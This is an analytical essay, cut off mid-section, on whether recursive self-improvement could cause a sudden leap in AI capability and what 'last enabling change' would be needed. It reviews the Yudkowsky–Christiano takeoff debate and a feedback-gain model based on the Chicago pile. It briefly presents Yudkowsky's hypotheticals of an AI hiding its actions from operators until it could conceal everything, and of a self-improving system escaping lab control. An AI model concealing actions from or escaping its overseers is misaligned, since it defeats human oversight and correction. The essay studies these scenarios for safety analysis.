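# Whether recursive self-improvement could cause a sudden jump in AI capability, and what the last enabling change would be

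## The argument that one last change could cause a sudden jump

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

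Some later writers have used the term "recursive self-improvement" more strictly than others. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study that starts from Good's passage, includes cases where people still do nearly all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, the process began some years ago. Ord's examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better ways of training neural networks, and today's use of AI to help write the code for new AI systems. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) defines the term just as loosely, as AI systems helping to train their successors. An advantage of the loose definition is that it leaves open whether an intelligence explosion follows.

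Recursive self-improvement is often discussed alongside a stronger claim, that AI will stay modest for a long time until one late and perhaps small modification, the last enabling change, takes it far beyond human ability. Good's argument does not establish that there will be such a change. He began with a machine that already far surpasses people, and in that passage he did not say whether people would reach such a machine gradually or suddenly.

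AI Impacts, a group that studies technological trends, writes in its review *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do) would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Ord adds that large jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

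### How Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim a well-known form in chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about how long the step from human-level to radically superhuman machine intelligence would take. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, sets out his model. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to make the system smarter). This equation is true by definition, so predicting growth requires assumptions about how the two quantities will change. If effort stays constant while recalcitrance falls to a hundredth of its previous value, intelligence grows a hundred times as fast.

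Bostrom thinks a late insight is one way recalcitrance could fall. Programmers might have nearly everything in place but lack a single key idea that has long eluded them. Until someone finds it, extra effort achieves little, because it goes into parts that cannot yet work together. Once someone does, years of earlier work take effect at once. If the same idea had come early, it would have had little immediate effect, because few of the other parts would have been ready.

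This argument is thin. A commenter in the reading group counted three arguments about algorithms in that part of the chapter, and noted that two of them explain only how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high. The third, the late insight, shows how recalcitrance could actually be low. The commenter found it conceivable but thought such things rarely happen on a large scale, and saw nothing in it specific to intelligence, since the same could be said of any engineering project.

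Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI theory and its dangers, had made a related case six years before Bostrom, in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist who is sceptical on this question. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted on 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process capable of improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "foom", the debate's term for extremely rapid escalation. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was the least likely outcome. He gave his reason a day later in *Hard Takeoff*. In ordinary research, human brains of roughly constant ability do the improving. A self-improving AI would also change the improver, and the difference resembles that between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it.

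When readers objected in the comments on the post, Yudkowsky answered that his forecast was less radical than it sounded, because the range of speeds people would find natural is narrow and he saw no reason for AI to fall within it. One critic replied that AI starts out within that range, because people will do all the work of improving it, possibly for many years, before it becomes very intelligent.

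Yudkowsky also considered sources of sudden progress other than recursion. These included windfalls of computing power and the point at which an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite a textbook on it. He also cited the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which emerged without any brain rewriting itself. He thought this gap "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, as in a machine that becomes far more powerful once it has its last gear. But he acknowledged that the two lineages have had time to accumulate many separate adaptations, so the human advantage may be their combined effect, and that the whole comparison may fail for machines that programmers build. He also conceded that anyone who posits such a final set of changes should explain what they were. He put no numbers on any of this and doubted that anyone could.

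### The argument in steps

With its assumptions written out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Building AI systems is intellectual work, and AI systems can come to do a growing part of it.
2. A system that is better at this work helps to build successors that are better at it still.
3. For a long time this loop does little. People do most of the improving, and progress stays near its earlier trend.
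4. One late modification, perhaps a small one, either turns the weak loop into a strong one or gives a system a general ability that its predecessors lacked. *(This is the premise that the last enabling change must carry.)*
5. From then on nothing holds improvement to a human pace, and the ceiling lies far above human ability.
6. So effective intelligence leaps far beyond that of earlier systems, with few or no systems in between.

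The first two premises come from Good. In a weak form they are hard to dispute, but they do not imply a sudden jump. Hanson began the 2008 exchange with the example of companies whose tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in cycles, and nobody expects such companies to grow explosively. AI Impacts argues that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world.

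The claim that the self-improvement loop does little for a long time is hard to reconcile with the claim that better systems help more. If better systems do help more, their help should have been growing all along, and the capability trend should have started to bend upward well before the last change. A defender of the argument has to explain why the help would stay near zero until that change and then rise suddenly.

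The assumption of a high ceiling could also be wrong. Ord lists several limits that might stop improvement early, including the available training data, the kind of chip or algorithm in use, and weaknesses of the system that starts the process. A low ceiling would make the jump smaller but not gradual.

The argument predicts a sudden jump only because of its remaining premise, the late modification that serves as the last enabling change. Without it, the other premises still permit very rapid growth, but real systems would spend at least a little time at each intermediate level.

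Bostrom's own conclusion is broader than this one. *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs his argument in ten steps, none of which involves a last insight. Effort rises after AI reaches human level, recalcitrance falls or holds steady, and superintelligence probably follows "within minutes to years". *Superintelligence 6* disputes this reasoning. It places the most controversial step just before AI takes over most of its own improvement, where Bostrom seems to assume either that growth is already explosive or that AI will soon be doing most of that work. Even if every step holds, the conclusion covers very different events, from a transition that takes minutes to one that takes years.

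### Sudden jumps and fast growth

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Duration alone does not show whether progress jumped, because that depends on the earlier trend. In AI Impacts' definition, a discontinuity occurs when a particular advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level that past progress would lead one to expect. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement.

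The group's example comes from the SSDF list, a long-running Swedish record of chess programs' ratings. The list shows a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. That jump was in a single game, and it was much smaller than the leap from modest capability to far beyond human level.

When jumps are measured in years of progress, the steeper the trend, the larger an advance must be to count as one. An eightfold gain equals three years of progress if the measure had been doubling every year, but only nine months if it had been doubling every three months, in which case it might not stand out.

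AI Impacts leaves the extrapolation to judgement. It also excludes measures that start from zero, because by this arithmetic the first scooter of a new brand represents infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. The exclusion matters for AI because someone can nearly always point to the first system that does some particular thing, even though that first may not show up on any broader measure.

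Recursive self-improvement by itself would produce fast but continuous growth, in which each step is only a little larger or quicker than the one before. AI Impacts therefore says that an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", though it allows that if growth became fast enough soon enough, it would look much like one to the people living through it. For example, if a capability doubled every week, weekly tests would show a smooth curve, while tests every four weeks would show sixteenfold leaps.

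A change can also fall in between, adding almost nothing at first but raising the growth rate from then on. No single step lands far above the old trend, but a year later the measure is far above it. Whether the change counts as a discontinuity depends on how much of the later progress is attributed to it, since each later step came from some further improvement. A last change that turns a weak self-improvement loop into a strong one has this effect. The growth rate rises abruptly, but the measure itself may keep growing without any gaps.

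### Before general AI or after it

Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the hypothesis that AGI will emerge suddenly from the hypothesis that an explosion in capabilities will follow once it exists. People often discuss the two together, though either could be true without the other. A laboratory might achieve general intelligence in a single step and then find it as hard to improve as human brains have proved to be. Or general ability might develop gradually over decades and only then lead to an explosion in capabilities.

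In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, describes how advanced AI might emerge gradually. Each year, AI systems become able to do some tasks that earlier ones could not. Individual systems grow broader, act over longer stretches of time and need less supervision. Eventually some system can do everything a person can do, but by then it may already outperform people at most tasks, and many other highly capable systems exist. He contrasts this with the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single system makes a massive jump. If AI emerges gradually, it is hard to find a date on which the last enabling change could have happened.

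He also argues that people would benefit if AI progress were gradual, and compares it to climate change. Governments have handled climate change poorly, but they are much better off knowing roughly how the climate will change than they would be if it changed overnight. With gradual progress, safety failures would also probably appear first in forms that don't destroy the world.

Garfinkel's two hypotheses are separate, but one could cause the other. AI Impacts notes that the feedback loop might start once AI matches people at certain tasks, including AI development, which could happen well before anyone recognises AI as human-level in general. Explosive growth would then come before AGI and cause its sudden emergence. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* observed that people might still have years or decades of warning if the explosion has to wait for an AI that can rewrite an AI textbook.

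Anyone who proposes a last enabling change has to say what it would affect. A missing idea about general intelligence would affect how AGI emerges, whereas automating the last human task in AI research would affect how fast AI advances once machines can do the rest. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other.

### What exactly would leap

Effective intelligence, a term Yudkowsky uses in *Hard Takeoff*, is the amount and quality of cognitive work a system can do, counting its ability, its speed and the number of copies running. It has no agreed unit, and nobody knows how to convert between these factors. Yudkowsky insisted that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists talking to each other are not like one scientist who has read all their papers. If he is right, a thousandfold increase in copies could be worth much less than a modest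 gain in ability.

Some of the recent economic models that Ord reviews track only the quantity of AI labour. In them, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the AI labour available from the same chips, but no system can do anything new. Ord calls this a model of a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

Ability on its own is hard to measure. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and some, such as François Chollet, think it lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than in the skills it already has. Ord raises a less familiar problem. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not show how much more intelligent one system is than another. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* illustrated this by asking whether a more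 powerful computer is twice as smart because it extracts twice as many square roots in a given time, or smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

In chess, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. A player's Elo rating is a logarithm of their underlying strength, where the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. A program that gains 40 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 26 per cent a year. Ord complains of papers that report only linear progress in chess, but that linearity is due at least as much to the Elo scale as to the programs.

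Measuring jumps in years of past progress reduces the difficulty. A jump worth five years in Elo is also worth five years in odds, provided that the same trend is extended as a straight line in Elo and an exponential in odds. This method does not help with choosing what to measure in the first place.

The choice of measure can make a small improvement look like a leap. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon, which is roughly how long a task would take a skilled person if the system succeeds at it half the time. Ord likens it to the engineer's mean time between failures. A system that fails at one task in a hundred averages a hundred tasks per failure, and one that fails at one in a thousand averages a thousand. If the system never fails, the figure becomes infinite, although the success rate has only risen from 99.9 to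 100 per cent.

A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of professional computer work that METR tests, however long the task. It might still be unable to keep learning on the job, or might need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, since the tasks don't test for either. Similarly, Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of system excel in fields where there is no clean way to score an answer. A small last improvement could therefore make one reasonable measure infinite without a jump in effective intelligence.

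## The objection that the last change is left unexplained

Critics of the argument complain that its defenders rarely say what the late modification is. Their complaint amounts to a dilemma about its size.

Suppose the last change is large, such as a discovery that gives a system a general reasoning ability its predecessors lacked. The system's capability would jump as soon as it ran, before it had improved anything. Recursive self-improvement might then add to that capability, but the discovery would explain most of the sudden jump.

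If the last change is small instead, some earlier system already had nearly everything the final one has, and it should have been doing nearly as much. For example, if the final system can do a year's worth of AI research in thirty days, and the last change made it 5 per cent faster, its predecessor would have needed about thirty-one and a half days. The acceleration would have started with that predecessor or an earlier one, and people would have watched it build over several generations.

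A defender of a sudden jump can reply that small changes sometimes have large effects. A petrol engine that lacks only spark plugs is nearly complete, but it doesn't run at all. Most defenders have something like this in mind, so the dispute is about whether AI still lacks such a part and, if so, why nobody would add it until late.

### The slightly worse version

Robin Hanson made this objection in a 2014 blog post, *I Still Don't Get Foom*, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He could accept that machines would eventually outdo people at nearly all mental work, but he could not see how one small project could go, within weeks, from being weaker than a single person to overpowering the world. Everyone else is trying to improve their software too, and better tools speed up whoever can buy them. Hanson was questioning whether one project could outrun all the others, so his objection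 would apply less to a sudden jump across the whole industry.

AI Impacts is sceptical of the argument from recursive self-improvement because feedback loops so rarely come to dominate. It names two things that would make the argument strong: a good reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, and quantitative models of the loop's variables that imply very fast growth. Either would help to show that growth will be fast, but a defender of a sudden jump would still have to show that the fast growth starts abruptly.

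Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the fullest version of the objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He adds that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the world almost as quickly. The objection depends mostly on this second claim, because hardly anyone denies that precursors exist.

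Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By one estimate, it now takes about 25 years to double. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so although Christiano's side of the debate is called "slow takeoff", in the terms used here he was predicting fast continuous growth. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he still gave the opposing view, "fast takeoff", about one chance in three.

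Part of his case is economic. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn enormous profits for six months. For the final system to arrive without warning, investors would have to pass up those profits.

He applied the same reasoning to recursion, arguing that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. A system that slightly accelerates AI research will come first, then one that accelerates it significantly, then one that accelerates it radically. He agreed that this leads to runaway growth but denied that it leads to a discontinuity, since each system only raises the speed a little further.

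Christiano worked through the timing in a 2021 online chat with Yudkowsky, published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He argued that at some point people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people alone would. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. AI overtakes human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, so progress at that point still happens on a human timescale. AI could be doubling its abilities every ten seconds by then only if it had skipped all the speeds in between. In another session with Yudkowsky, Christiano claimed that AI's self-improvement would at first proceed on the same timescale as the human-driven progress it replaced.

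This is a strong argument if AI's share of the work grows steadily. It is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks AI's contribution could go from negligible to dominant in one step, because that person already rejects the premise of steady growth.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In his reply to the 2018 essay, Yudkowsky granted that a precursor nearly always exists if one looks hard enough, but wrote that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." He argued that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology may have less than 10 per cent of the effect.

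He gave several examples, beginning with the Wright brothers, who built machines before their Flyer but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. No earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also cited the first nuclear pile and the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which have since become separate arguments. He said he had trouble thinking of any clear case in which most of the technology produced a proportionate share of the impact.

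One reply to this objection is that a system may contain nineteen of the twenty insights it needs and still have far less than 95 per cent of the ability, because the insights may depend on one another. Yudkowsky also thought that AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, added few new ideas to existing AI but still broke the trend in computer Go.

Even if ability rises smoothly, its effects may change suddenly. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from them. It would not act, because it would expect to be caught. If it could hide everything, it would act, so a small gain in ability would completely change its behaviour.

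The rest of the reply concerns recursion. Yudkowsky described an AI that tentatively helps a laboratory build smaller AIs. Its successor, applied to its own design, produces a system substantially better at building AIs. The excited staff give this new system ten times the computing power, and a few steps later it has escaped their control. He meant the scenario only to show that a precursor could have 95 per cent of the code without anything like 95 per cent of the effect, and insisted that it was not a forecast.

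Yudkowsky also objected that Christiano had shown that mediocre self-improvement comes before great self-improvement, but not that it comes years before. He thought the interval might be a month, or even an hour, because humans went from poor tools for thought to building AI so quickly on an evolutionary scale.

His cases do refute the general rule that having most of a technology brings at least a modest share of its effect, but they are weaker examples of a leap. The Wrights' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds. Bitcoin was small and hard to use at first, and took about a decade to become a large industry. In both cases a threshold separated versions that worked from those that didn't, but the first working version was feeble and needed years of improvement to have a large effect. Bitcoin had no predecessor with a tenth of its later business partly because early Bitcoin was itself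 that smaller version.

Christiano made a similar point about Codex, an early AI system for writing code. He thought the main question about a discontinuity is whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be a very big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before. To cause a sudden jump, a last enabling change would therefore have to produce something that is powerful the first time it works.

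Christiano also declined to defend any claim about how much technology the systems share. His main view was that whatever the dangerous system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. If a system can explode in capability within a day, then a system built years earlier could have done so within a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to explode. This version of the objection is harder to answer with the Wright brothers because it compares what systems can do, regardless of how many parts they share.

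Yudkowsky compared the last change to attaching the plug on an electrical device, but immediately withdrew the analogy as facile. He preferred the example of an AI project that fails until someone tells the team about a particular training trick. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but did not expect it at the leading edge of the field, where people have already found the easy improvements. Both accepted that small fixes can have large effects, but they disagreed about whether the best-funded teams in the world could all miss one.

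### Thresholds in the results

Steady technical progress can have sudden consequences if there is a payoff threshold, a level of performance at which the benefit jumps. AI Impacts gives the example of boats. Their range might grow a little every year, which changes nothing for many years, until one year a boat can reach the next island.

The reviewer on Astral Codex Ten made up a version for AI, in which a system's effective IQ triples every year but people can measure it only vaguely. The same growth rate takes the system from 5 to 15 in one year, when it earns a paper in a third-tier journal, and from 66 to 200 in a later year, when it transforms society. Gwern, a commenter on the debate, thought something similar had already happened with language models. Researchers measured how well the models predicted text, and that score improved steadily, but no one could tell from it in advance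 at which value the models would become useful.

Competition with people could also create a threshold. If nearly all valuable work goes to whoever does it best, a system's earnings could jump from almost nothing to a fortune when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. AI Impacts considers this argument weak because people differ widely in skill and a machine will pass them at different times on different tasks.

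The main counterargument is that developers will see a valuable threshold coming and spend more to reach it. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, while extra speed otherwise helps only slightly. Makers whose guns now reach 100 metres per second would pay to develop the faster gun, even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Buyers would then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so the value per unit of cost would hardly jump. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since they brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. It calls the argument theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

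Even if the argument is sound, it offers less reassurance than it may seem to. In the example, spending smooths the value for money that buyers get, but the speed of guns still jumps from 100 to 500 metres per second, and the new gun's price would make little difference to an army facing it. The argument therefore bears at best indirectly on whether effective intelligence could jump. It helps mainly by suggesting that many people would be working towards the threshold from different directions, and that some of them would sell what they had made along the way.

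It also assumes that developers know where the threshold is, and Yudkowsky thought they often don't. In a follow-up comment he borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of secrets, which are things that could be discovered but that few people believe are there to discover. The Wrights spent very little compared with what people were then spending on travelling machines as a whole, and the money spent elsewhere didn't produce the intermediate steps before the Flyer. Similarly, a team might put a billion dollars into the decisive approach to AI before anyone else had put in a hundred million, even with vast sums going into other kinds of AI.

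Christiano accepted that a technology is easier to improve by a large amount when little money has gone into it, but he expected investment in AI to become so heavy that few such opportunities would remain. He told Yudkowsky that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a single year. He also said he would not be surprised if a project picked out for its success returned ten times its cost, but he would be surprised if a project cost $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year.

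Yudkowsky also argued that law and bureaucracy create thresholds. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work. On this account, weaker systems would barely affect economic output, and the first visible effect would come from a system powerful enough to get around the obstacles. But people could still build intermediate systems under such rules. Developers would see the progress in tests and could use the systems in their own research, where far fewer rules apply.

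Christiano allowed for a similar case. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. The last enabling change would then be a decision to use technology that already existed.

### What recursion was meant to prove

Defenders have also said that critics misread the role of recursion in the argument. In a 2022 post, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger describe the debates of around 2008 from the perspective of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Many people then doubted that AI could far exceed human ability, or thought that growth would continue as usual if it did. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, expected transistor density to keep doubling at the same pace even after machines could do the research. Soares and Bensinger write that recursion was a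 cautious argument against such views, made to support the one conclusion that sufficiently smart AI will rapidly leave people far behind, and they still think it is correct.

They also concede that people might fumble their way to a general AI that can do drastic things before it does much self-improvement, because the first such systems may be too complicated for even the systems themselves to understand. They consider an early boost from self-improvement plausible, but no longer assume it has to come first.

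One commenter disputed their history, arguing that self-improvement was central to what MIRI's staff expected and not just a debating point. The commenter pointed out that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had planned to build a "seed AI", a small and well-understood program designed to improve itself. Soares and Bensinger do say that a seed AI was one of Yudkowsky's top guesses before the rise of deep learning, the now dominant method of training large neural networks on data. Whoever is right about 2008, the concession matters for the dilemma because if AI can do drastic things before it improves itself, the change that needs explaining is whatever gave it those abilities, not recursion.

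Christiano, commenting on the post, asked why AI should be so good at AI research. Improving AI is one of many jobs people do, and he expected machines to surpass people at it at about the same time as at other jobs. He guessed that AI would be superhuman at between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research. By then it would be earning large sums elsewhere, and people would still be doing parts of the research, so progress would speed up over years. He added that the coding systems of the day learned to program with much the same tools and habits as people, whereas Yudkowsky had once imagined that a machine would have something like an extra sense for code.

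Soares replied that his view did not depend on self-improvement. He expected a system to cross whichever threshold came first, either the one for improving itself or the one that separated humans from other apes, and he suspected that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes conflated the two.

Christiano's question has no obvious answer. AI might become good at AI research sooner than at most work, because much of that research is programming, where a machine can often check its own results. But this would hardly help the case for a jump, because the loop would start while the systems were still weak, leaving more time for their contribution to grow gradually.

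### Does the argument beg the question?

In its simplest form, the argument for a jump is circular. Capability is supposed to leap because a late change will make it leap, but the only support for that change is the conclusion that capability will leap. Bostrom's appeal to a missing insight is close to circular, because he describes what the insight would do without saying what it would be.

The fuller versions of the argument aren't circular. They propose that capability depends on a threshold, or that present systems lack a particular component. Such claims may be badly supported, but they could be true or false whether or not a jump follows. So the objection shows that the argument is incomplete, but not that AI will improve smoothly.

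Yudkowsky thought the critics were guilty of something similar. He complained that Christiano's essay treats smoothness as the default and then finds reasons to doubt each argument against it, and said one could write the opposite essay by assuming a sudden takeoff and doubting every argument for a gradual one. He had a point, because the claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect depends on how ability turns into consequences, which nobody has measured for systems near or above human level.

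But gradual progress is the better default. The reviewer on Astral Codex Ten compared the situation to driving across a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. A huge cliff could be ahead, but believing in it takes more evidence than believing that the slope continues, even if the road has already passed a few smaller cliffs. Expecting a sudden jump means predicting a specific kind of gap, where more technology brings almost no return and then suddenly brings superintelligence. The reviewer saw no particular evidence for such gaps and mostly sided with Christiano, while allowing that the debate had moved opinion somewhat towards Yudkowsky. A more recent essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly argues that self-improvement in AI is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

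Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a test, because steady growth and steady growth that ends in a sudden catastrophe look alike until the end. They eventually disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 per cent or more. Christiano first put it below 4 per cent and later raised it to 8. At the 2025 contest, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score, so Yudkowsky had made the better forecast. But the result is weak evidence for a jump. Christiano had said at the time that little money had gone into machine mathematics and that large gains might be easy to find there, and on either view one would expect fast progress in such a field.

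### Four requirements for a last enabling change

After this debate, a defender of the jump still has four things to supply. Neither side listed them, but each answers an objection from one of the critics.

1. **What the change is.** It needs a description that somebody could check, such as a method, a component or a task that machines take over. "A key insight" is not enough, because any surprise could count as one afterwards.
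2. **Why it comes late.** If a simple change makes a product ten times better, companies have every reason to make it early. The reviewer of the debate compared an AI field that missed one to a company that designs brilliant products for years and forgets to hire anyone to sell them. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make*, a later discussion of the same dispute, turns on whether people will keep pursuing every simple yet powerful change to their AIs. A defender could answer that the change is hard to think of, that it is useless until other parts are ready, or that it depends on computing power nobody had before.
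3. **Why its effect is large.** The change has to raise effective intelligence itself by a great deal, or raise the growth rate so sharply that a great deal follows at once. Making something work for the first time does not meet this, as the twelve-second flight shows. Nor does crossing a threshold in profit or in law, if the underlying ability was already there.
4. **Why no partial version has a nearly equal effect earlier.** This is Christiano's system that explodes in a month, years before the one that explodes in a day. The defender has to show that half of the change, or a crude form of it, achieves almost nothing, or else that the interval between the crude form and the full one is too short to matter.

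Some of these requirements are hard to meet together. The larger a change's effect, the more people will pay to find it, and the harder it is to explain why they found it so late. Bostrom's proposed insight meets some of the requirements but not all four. It would explain why the change came late and had a large effect, and perhaps a single idea cannot be found in parts, but Bostrom does not say what the idea is.

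## Crossing the point at which improvement sustains itself

One candidate for the last enabling change is whichever modification first makes AI's self-improvement self-sustaining. Until then, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the effect dies away unless people keep adding improvements of their own. Once each improvement leads to a larger one, progress would accelerate even if people stopped working on it. Unlike Bostrom's missing insight, the last modification could be quite ordinary, because it only has to bring the process past this threshold.

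The quantity to watch is the feedback gain, k, which is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes in the next round. Suppose people contribute a fixed amount of improvement, h, in every round, and AI adds k times whatever the previous round brought. If x(n) is the total improvement in round n, then

x(n+1) = k·x(n) + h

When the gain k is below 1, improvement per round settles at h/(1−k). With a gain of 0.5 that is 2h, so research runs at twice the speed people would manage alone. With 0.9 it is 10h, and with 0.99 it is 100h. When k is 1 or above, improvement per round keeps growing.

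If k rises slowly, people get plenty of warning before the threshold. Research would be running at five times its old speed when k was 0.8 and at twenty times when k was 0.95. But suppose k stays at 0.5 for years until one modification raises it to 1.1. Improvement per round would stay at 2h until then, and people would see no sign in the record that a threshold was near. The argument for a sudden jump requires something like this second case.

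Even then, the leap takes time. Improvement rises from 2h to 3.2h in the first round after the change, reaches about 21h by the tenth, and passes 100h in the 24th. If the same change had raised k to 3, improvement would have passed 100h in the fourth round. The speed of the leap therefore depends heavily on how far k ends up above 1 and how long each round takes.

A slow rise in k gives good warning only because improvement has time to settle. If k rose by 0.1 every round, starting from 0.5, improvement would be only 3.7h when k reached 0.9, rather than the 10h at which it would settle, and k would reach 1 a round later. People could also misread a doubling of progress, which might mean that k has risen from 0 to 0.5, or only that companies have raised h by doubling what they put into research.

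### The Chicago pile

The standard illustration of such a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, which a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started on 2 December 1942 in a disused racket court at the University of Chicago. The reactor was a stack of graphite and uranium about 20 feet tall. Its 57 layers weighed more than 770,000 pounds, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Celebrating the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction from 1942*.

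A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it and release more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The pile's multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Adding uranium raised k because each neutron had more chances to hit an atom before escaping. Cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons, lowered k.

According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so his team put in cadmium rods before adding the last layer. They then drew out a rod six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and levelled off, as the formula h/(1−k) predicts if h stands for the neutrons that uranium emits spontaneously. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until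 he shut the pile down 28 minutes later. By then, according to If Anyone Builds It's *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, radioactivity had risen 16,000-fold.

Yudkowsky brought up the pile again in 2021, when he answered Christiano's claim that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He agreed that an almost critical pile had come before the critical one, but only an hour before. Christiano also claimed that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky objected that simple models of feedback show "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a gain of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

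The gap takes many rounds to open. Starting from nothing, a process with a gain of 0.999 reaches 95h after a hundred rounds, and one with a gain of 1.001 reaches 105h. After a thousand rounds, the figures are about 630h and 1,700h. They differ enormously only after ten thousand rounds, at 1,000h and roughly 22 million h. A chain reaction can run through ten thousand rounds in about a second. If a round of AI improvement took a month, a hundred rounds would take more than eight years, and the two processes would look much alike throughout.

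The pile's builders also had more than an hour's warning. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth, includes a graph of neutron activity growing as the builders added layers. Well before the critical layer, they began taking out the cadmium strips once a day, with precautions, to see how close they were. They could do this because they knew what to measure and could predict the threshold from theory.

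Yudkowsky's main lesson is that nobody has such a theory for AI, and a detail of Fermi's experiment makes this more worrying. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from fission emerge late, from the decay of the fragments. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 with these delayed neutrons included but only 0.9946 without them, so they limited how fast the reaction could grow. Fermi kept k below the point, about 0.6 per cent higher, at which he knew the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, would sustain the reaction by themselves. The level would then have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

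This second threshold is a better model for a sudden jump than the first, because a tiny change in k multiplies the speed of growth more than a thousandfold. Something similar could happen in AI if improvements came through both slow routes, such as building chip factories, and quick ones, such as rewriting software. Improvement might sustain itself at the pace of the factories for a while, until a small gain let the quick routes sustain it alone. The comparison shows that a feedback process can behave this way, but not that AI's quick routes are close to sustaining themselves. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy.

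### What thought earns when it is reinvested

Yudkowsky thinks the debate depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using what it already has to improve itself. He sketches what the world would look like if these returns were low, medium or high.

With k well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For many computing problems, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself might gain only log(w). Reinvesting that gain raises the total only slightly, to log(w + log(w)), which for w = 1,000 is a rise from 6.908 to 6.915 using natural logarithms. In that case, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only logarithmically more than one, and it might not be worth building them.

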